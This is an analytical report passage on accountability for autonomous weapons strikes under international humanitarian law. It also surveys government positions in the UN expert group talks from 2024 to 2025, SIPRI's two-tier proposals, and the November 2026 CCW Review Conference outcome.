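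It may also be hard to identify who was at fault. Some experts think that one commander must answer for the decision to use an AWS, including all the legal judgements behind it. Others think that people throughout the chain of command share this responsibility. A commander may be unable to comply with the law because a developer or planner made a bad decision months earlier. The difficulty of identifying who was at fault is a bigger problem for a criminal prosecution, which must prove a particular person's guilt, than for a claim against the state, which covers everyone who acted on its behalf.

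Investigators then have to find out what caused the strike. If the software is opaque, they may struggle to tell a programming error from a faulty sensor, enemy interference or a poor decision by the user. But AWS could make some investigations easier, because digital logs can record what the system detected and what its operators did. Bo and colleagues wrote that the overall effect on investigations was not well understood. Logs would probably help more in establishing the sequence of events than in judging whether a commander had taken enough care.

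### If the munition killed people on the bus

Suppose the munition over the farmland killed passengers on the bus. If the commander had set out to kill civilians by choosing a target profile that matched buses, a court could convict the commander of a war crime, and the state would also be responsible. The delay between launch and strike would make little difference. If a developer had secretly altered the profile, the developer could be guilty instead of the commander. The state's responsibility would then depend on its relationship with the developer and on whether it had properly reviewed the weapon.

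The case is harder if the commander was reckless, for example if they knew that buses used the road but launched without finding out when, indifferent to whether one would be there. The state would probably have violated the duty to take precautions, and perhaps the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it is uncertain whether the commander would be guilty of a war crime. The case for guilt would be much stronger if the commander knew that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm, even though the armoured vehicle was a lawful target.

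An operator might also have seen the bus arrive and failed to suspend the attack. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (2023), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, raises the question of whether this could count as a deliberate attack on civilians. According to the post, it is unsettled whether either recklessness or an omission can satisfy the requirements for a war crime.

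The strike would have been an honest mistake if the commander had closed the road, the army had tested the munition thoroughly, and an unforeseeable fault had made the munition misidentify a bus as an armoured vehicle. Nobody would then be guilty of a war crime. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL, so on its view the state would probably not be responsible either. Switzerland argues that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, even when a malfunction causes them. The two positions may be closer than they look, because Switzerland refers to *unlawful* acts, which leaves open when a malfunction makes an attack unlawful. If investigators found that the army had skipped an important test, the state would find it much harder to call the strike an accident.

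### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some critics argue that AWS create a "responsibility gap", in which civilians could die in an unlawful attack without anyone being held responsible. A court can't punish a machine, and it can't convict a commander who neither intended nor foresaw the deaths. The developers may be too remote from the attack to be guilty.

This argument holds only if criminal punishment is the kind of accountability that matters, and if either the harm is unforeseeable or recklessness is not enough for guilt. Ordinary weapons also cause accidents for which nobody is to blame, so the argument needs a reason to treat AWS differently. One possible reason is that AWS will cause more of these accidents. Bo and colleagues cite "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents in complex, tightly connected systems are inevitable given enough time. But armed forces that know this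 can foresee that accidents will happen, even if they can't predict which attack will go wrong. That gives them a reason to take more care before using the weapons at all.

Others reply that existing law already provides an answer. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) accepts that some military AI may complicate individual responsibility but argues that it raises no unique issues for state responsibility. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*, the UN expert group affirmed in its 2022 report that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts, including those that may involve autonomous weapons.

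That reply seems right, but it only works if there was a wrongful act, there is evidence, the conduct can be attributed to the state, and another state is willing to pursue the matter. Even a successful claim would lead to reparation rather than a conviction. The critics therefore seem to have a good point about reckless individuals, even if the state is responsible for what they did.

Bo and colleagues recommend that governments specify what each person involved must know and do, and identify technical features that make violations difficult to trace. Clearer duties would make it easier to show that a state had broken the law, and might help prosecutors. But they would not make recklessness a war crime where the law currently requires intent or knowledge, or provide compensation for an accident that broke no rule. Compensation for such accidents would require governments to agree that a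 state must pay for harm caused by its AWS even when nobody was at fault.

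## How governments and NGOs took up these questions in the UN talks

Only governments could create such a duty to compensate, and they have discussed new rules on AWS mainly in the GGE. The two Yearbook chapters that Palayer co-wrote mostly report which government said what there in 2024 and 2025. Palayer and his co-authors add some judgements, mainly about why governments disagree and how much the talks might achieve. For many of the positions, they cite the newsletter of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme whose parent organisation belongs to the campaign for a treaty.

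### What governments agreed on in 2024

The GGE met for ten days in 2024. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text, a regularly updated draft of possible elements of an agreement. Palayer and Bruun report that nobody disputed that LAWS are prohibited if people cannot use them in compliance with IHL. Most governments, with Russia the main exception, agreed that this prohibition covers systems whose behaviour and effects people cannot reasonably anticipate or control.

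Delegations disagreed about systems whose effects nobody can explain or trace back to the people responsible. Austria, Mexico, Pakistan, Palestine and the ICRC argued that such systems are incompatible with IHL. The United States warned against confusing compliance with the behaviour needed to achieve it. Pakistan replied that requirements to explain and trace effects have a basis in IHL, but that states had never been forced to think about them. The US position is right insofar as an opaque weapon could still strike only lawful targets, but opacity would make a strike like the one on the bus harder to investigate.

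A large group, including New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine and the ICRC, wanted to keep LAWS out of areas where civilians are present and to allow attacks only on objects, not people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed these categorical limits because they think compliance depends on the context. The limits would rule out the attack over the farmland, because civilians use the road. Without the limits, the commander would have to judge whether the attack was lawful.

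Testing, legal reviews and training had broad support, but governments disagreed on whether such measures should be binding. Governments also paid more attention to bias than in earlier years.

Palayer and Bruun attributed the constructive mood largely to the GGE not having to adopt a report that year. Governments still disagreed about whether a treaty was necessary and whether new rules should rest on IHL alone. Palayer and Bruun considered it "far from guaranteed" that the substance of the discussions would make it into a consensus report in 2026.

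### Disputes over wording in 2025

In 2025 the GGE spent much of its time on how to describe the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", which is in the group's mandate. Most others wanted to delete it, partly because an agreement limited to "lethal" systems might not cover weapons that injure people or damage objects. The ICRC suggested keeping the word but making clear that systems without lethal effects are not excluded, a compromise that Israel and the United States initially supported.

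India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets. They warned that without "identify", it could also cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word might make the description too narrow.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin judge that these disputes reflect governments' vested interests in how many kinds of weapon a future agreement would cover. That seems plausible but does not explain every position. The United Kingdom, for example, has its own guided missiles and still argued against the narrower wording.

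The other main subject was the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most governments endorsed it, and many liked that it included both "control" and "judgment", which they saw as different but equally important. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that IHL already implicitly requires both. The United States considered them useful guidance on how to comply with IHL, but not existing legal requirements. India and Israel worried that the phrase might imply that human control was needed at every stage, from design to use.

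A commander might launch an AWS with very little control over it, and it might happen to hit only enemy tanks. If control is a legal requirement, the commander may still have broken the law. If control is only a means of compliance, the commander has broken the law only by violating some other rule, such as the duty to take precautions. The phrase therefore does not settle the older dispute over whether IHL regulates only effects or also requires human judgement.

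### The push for negotiations

In September 2025, Brazil delivered a statement on behalf of 42 parties to the CCW that were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text. The parties did not specify whether the instrument should be legally binding. Germany and Pakistan both joined the statement, although they had disagreed about categorical limits the year before. Other governments saw no need for negotiations because they considered existing law sufficient.

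On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on LAWS by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. The United States had voted for the previous year's resolution, and Israel had abstained. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin think the change of US administration, geopolitical tensions and objections to the text probably help explain the shift.

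The assembly called on the CCW parties to complete their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but it scheduled no new meetings, so states that voted for the resolution were not voting for a treaty. The three authors infer that governments were waiting to see what the GGE would achieve in 2026.

### How a two-tiered approach could work

Many governments now favour a two-tiered approach, which would ban some AWS and restrict the rest. They have not settled what belongs in each tier. In her August 2024 report, Bruun lists four of the proposals:

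| Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions and limits | Things that states and users must do |
| Rules on development | Rules on use |
| Prohibitions | Limits and requirements for all other AWS |
| A ban on "fully" autonomous weapons | Rules for "partially" autonomous ones |

Bruun uses the third version, in which tier 1 covers types and uses of AWS that would be unlawful in all circumstances. The CCW protocols on mines and incendiary weapons already combine bans with restrictions in a similar way.

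SIPRI brought 22 experts to Stockholm in January 2024 to find out what people would put in each tier. The two loitering munitions in its scenarios operate without a communication link, so nobody can supervise them or call them back. The anti-armour munition can search 20 square kilometres for two hours, and the anti-personnel one can fly for 20 minutes.

| Target or technology | Participants' views |
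|---|---|
| Enemy tanks, with no civilians in the area | Most accepted the attack |
| Pick-up trucks in military use, where civilians might be present | More than half would never let AWS attack objects that are military only by use |
| Soldiers in trenches | Evenly divided |
| Civilians taking a direct part in the fighting | All rejected the scenario, and almost all would rule out such attacks in any context |
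| Target recognition developed with machine learning before use | About half would ban it |
| Target recognition that keeps learning after activation | Most would ban it |

In the scenario, machine learning raised the anti-armour munition's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent. Half the participants still objected because users would find the weapon's behaviour harder to understand and anticipate. Many also considered 85 per cent accuracy too low in any context, though others would have accepted it where a miss would harm no one.

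Participants often cared more about combinations of features than about any single one. Most saw a problem when at least two of three things were unpredictable: the target, the surroundings and the weapon. A rule based on such combinations could allow a machine-learning system to attack tanks in an empty desert but not trucks near a village.

Bruun suggests building both tiers around human agency, by which she means users' ability to reasonably anticipate and control what an AWS does. Tier 1 would ban designs and uses that always prevent this. Tier 2 would set out what users must know about the weapon and its surroundings, who is responsible for what, and which combinations to avoid.

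This idea appealed to people who otherwise disagreed, probably in part because it leaves so much open. Those who demand supervision until the last minute and those who accept a decision made an hour earlier can both say they want users to have "reasonable" control. Governments would still have to settle that difference in tier 2. Bruun also acknowledges that most participants were IHL lawyers, and that discussing limits on weapons can seem to legitimise ones that some people think should not exist.

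### Where an agreement could come from

In September 2025, Blanchard and Goussac examined the choice of forum for the talks. The CCW has the most expertise on the subject, and the main military powers take part in its meetings, but its consensus rule can lead to deadlock. The General Assembly includes nearly every state and can decide by majority. However, many interviewees thought an agreement would have little effect without the states most likely to develop AWS, and some doubted that a majority vote shows real global agreement.

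Governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Interviewees mostly considered this unlikely or undesirable until governments had tried every option within the UN.

Instead of a treaty, governments could adopt a political declaration, publish guidance on how existing law applies, or set up a standing panel to follow the technology. Blanchard and Goussac argue that public debate obscures these options by reducing the choice to a yes or no on a treaty. They recommend building on the rolling text whichever option governments choose, because it records the views of a large and varied group of states.

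They blame the slow progress on a lack of political will and leadership rather than a lack of common ground. Governments do share the common ground they identify, but it is mostly about the forum, the two-tiered structure and the use of IHL as the main legal framework. Governments also disagree about what IHL requires, and political will alone would not settle that disagreement.

### Is humanitarian law enough?

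Before the UN talks began, some NGOs already wanted a treaty. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs, calls on its website for new law to ensure human control over force. It also warns of "digital dehumanisation", in which technology reduces the value of human beings.

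Rules based only on IHL would not fully address this concern, because they would not cover police use of AWS in peacetime. IHL also allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, so it gives little support to the view that a machine should never select a person to kill. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the targeting of humans by such weapons "a moral line that must not be crossed" in 2024, and urged states to adopt a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

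When 96 states met for informal consultations in New York in May 2025, many welcomed the chance to discuss human rights, policing and the spread of AWS to armed groups. Most still preferred to keep the main talks under the CCW for now.

Governments that consider existing law sufficient want the GGE to clarify how that law applies instead of writing new rules. The United States also argued in 2023 that banning AWS from populated areas could harm civilians. If an army is defending a town, an accurate AWS with a small warhead might endanger fewer people than the alternatives. This is a good argument against a blanket ban near civilians, but it does not address policing or the moral objection to machines that target people.

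The moral objection needs more explanation too. Several participants in SIPRI's 2024 exercise said they would not use anti-personnel AWS even if IHL allowed it, but Bruun notes that they rarely explained their ethical concerns in detail. Governments would need to know, for example, whether the objection extends to using AWS against crewed tanks, which a few participants opposed.

### SIPRI's part in the talks

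SIPRI held an online briefing for GGE delegates on 29 June 2021 to launch that year's legal report. Switzerland's disarmament ambassador, Felix Baumann, opened the event, and an ICRC legal adviser spoke. On 3 March 2026, SIPRI and Canada's Department of National Defence held a side event at the GGE in Geneva about a separate report on buying military AI.

The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded the August 2024 and September 2025 reports, and government lawyers and policy advisers took part in the 2024 exercise. The funding shows that some governments found the work useful enough to pay for, but not that it changed anyone's position.

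The evidence that governments and NGOs took up SIPRI's legal reports is thin, although they may still cite them. SIPRI researchers wrote the Yearbook chapters that cite the reports, and two SIPRI authors, Boulanin and Bo, wrote the 2023 post about accountability on the ICRC's blog. A citation in a government's working paper or an NGO's submission would be better evidence, although even that might show only that the drafters knew the report.

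Similar ideas are even weaker evidence of SIPRI's influence. In July 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, launched the scenario collection by Persi Paoli and colleagues, which Lopez Conte (2026) introduced in *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*. SIPRI had recommended working through scenarios in March 2023, and Yasmin Afina, a co-author of the UNIDIR collection, took part in SIPRI's 2024 exercise. But UNIDIR had already published a report on its own table-top exercises in 2021, so it did not need SIPRI to suggest the method. Likewise, the GGE recognised that the human role depends on the context in 2019, before SIPRI's first legal report in this series.

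### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW parties had to decide at their Review Conference in November what would follow. The group's final session ended on 4 September with doubts over whether governments would agree on international rules, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

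On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The group, led by Ireland, wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. France and Germany supported the call, but the United Kingdom did not. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL.

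The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). By midweek, the NGO coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but all 128 parties had to accept the outcome.

The talks ended early on 21 November after an all-night session. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that they will keep talking until 2028. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for blocking legal rules.

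Press accounts of the outcome differed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) emphasised that the talks failed to secure a mandate for a binding treaty, while The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the decision as a step towards an agreement. Both are partly right. The GGE's old mandate covered only "a set of elements of an instrument", and governments have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. But they must still decide by consensus, so a single government could again prevent a binding result.

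Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding agreement puts civilians at risk because armed forces are already using the technology. The outcome also means governments will miss Guterres's deadline for a treaty.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin had expected 2026 to be "a defining year" for the debate, but doubted whether the GGE could reach agreement. Their doubts were justified, but the year settled less than they had expected. Governments kept the talks under the CCW Convention and put off the decision on legal force. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin had also written that the appeal of moving to the General Assembly or outside the UN would depend on whether the GGE could agree on a way forward. The new mandate gives governments that prefer the CCW Convention a reason to stay with it until 2028. Those that want a treaty sooner could turn to the General Assembly,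 where Russia could not block a majority, but neither Russia nor the United States would have to join the resulting treaty.
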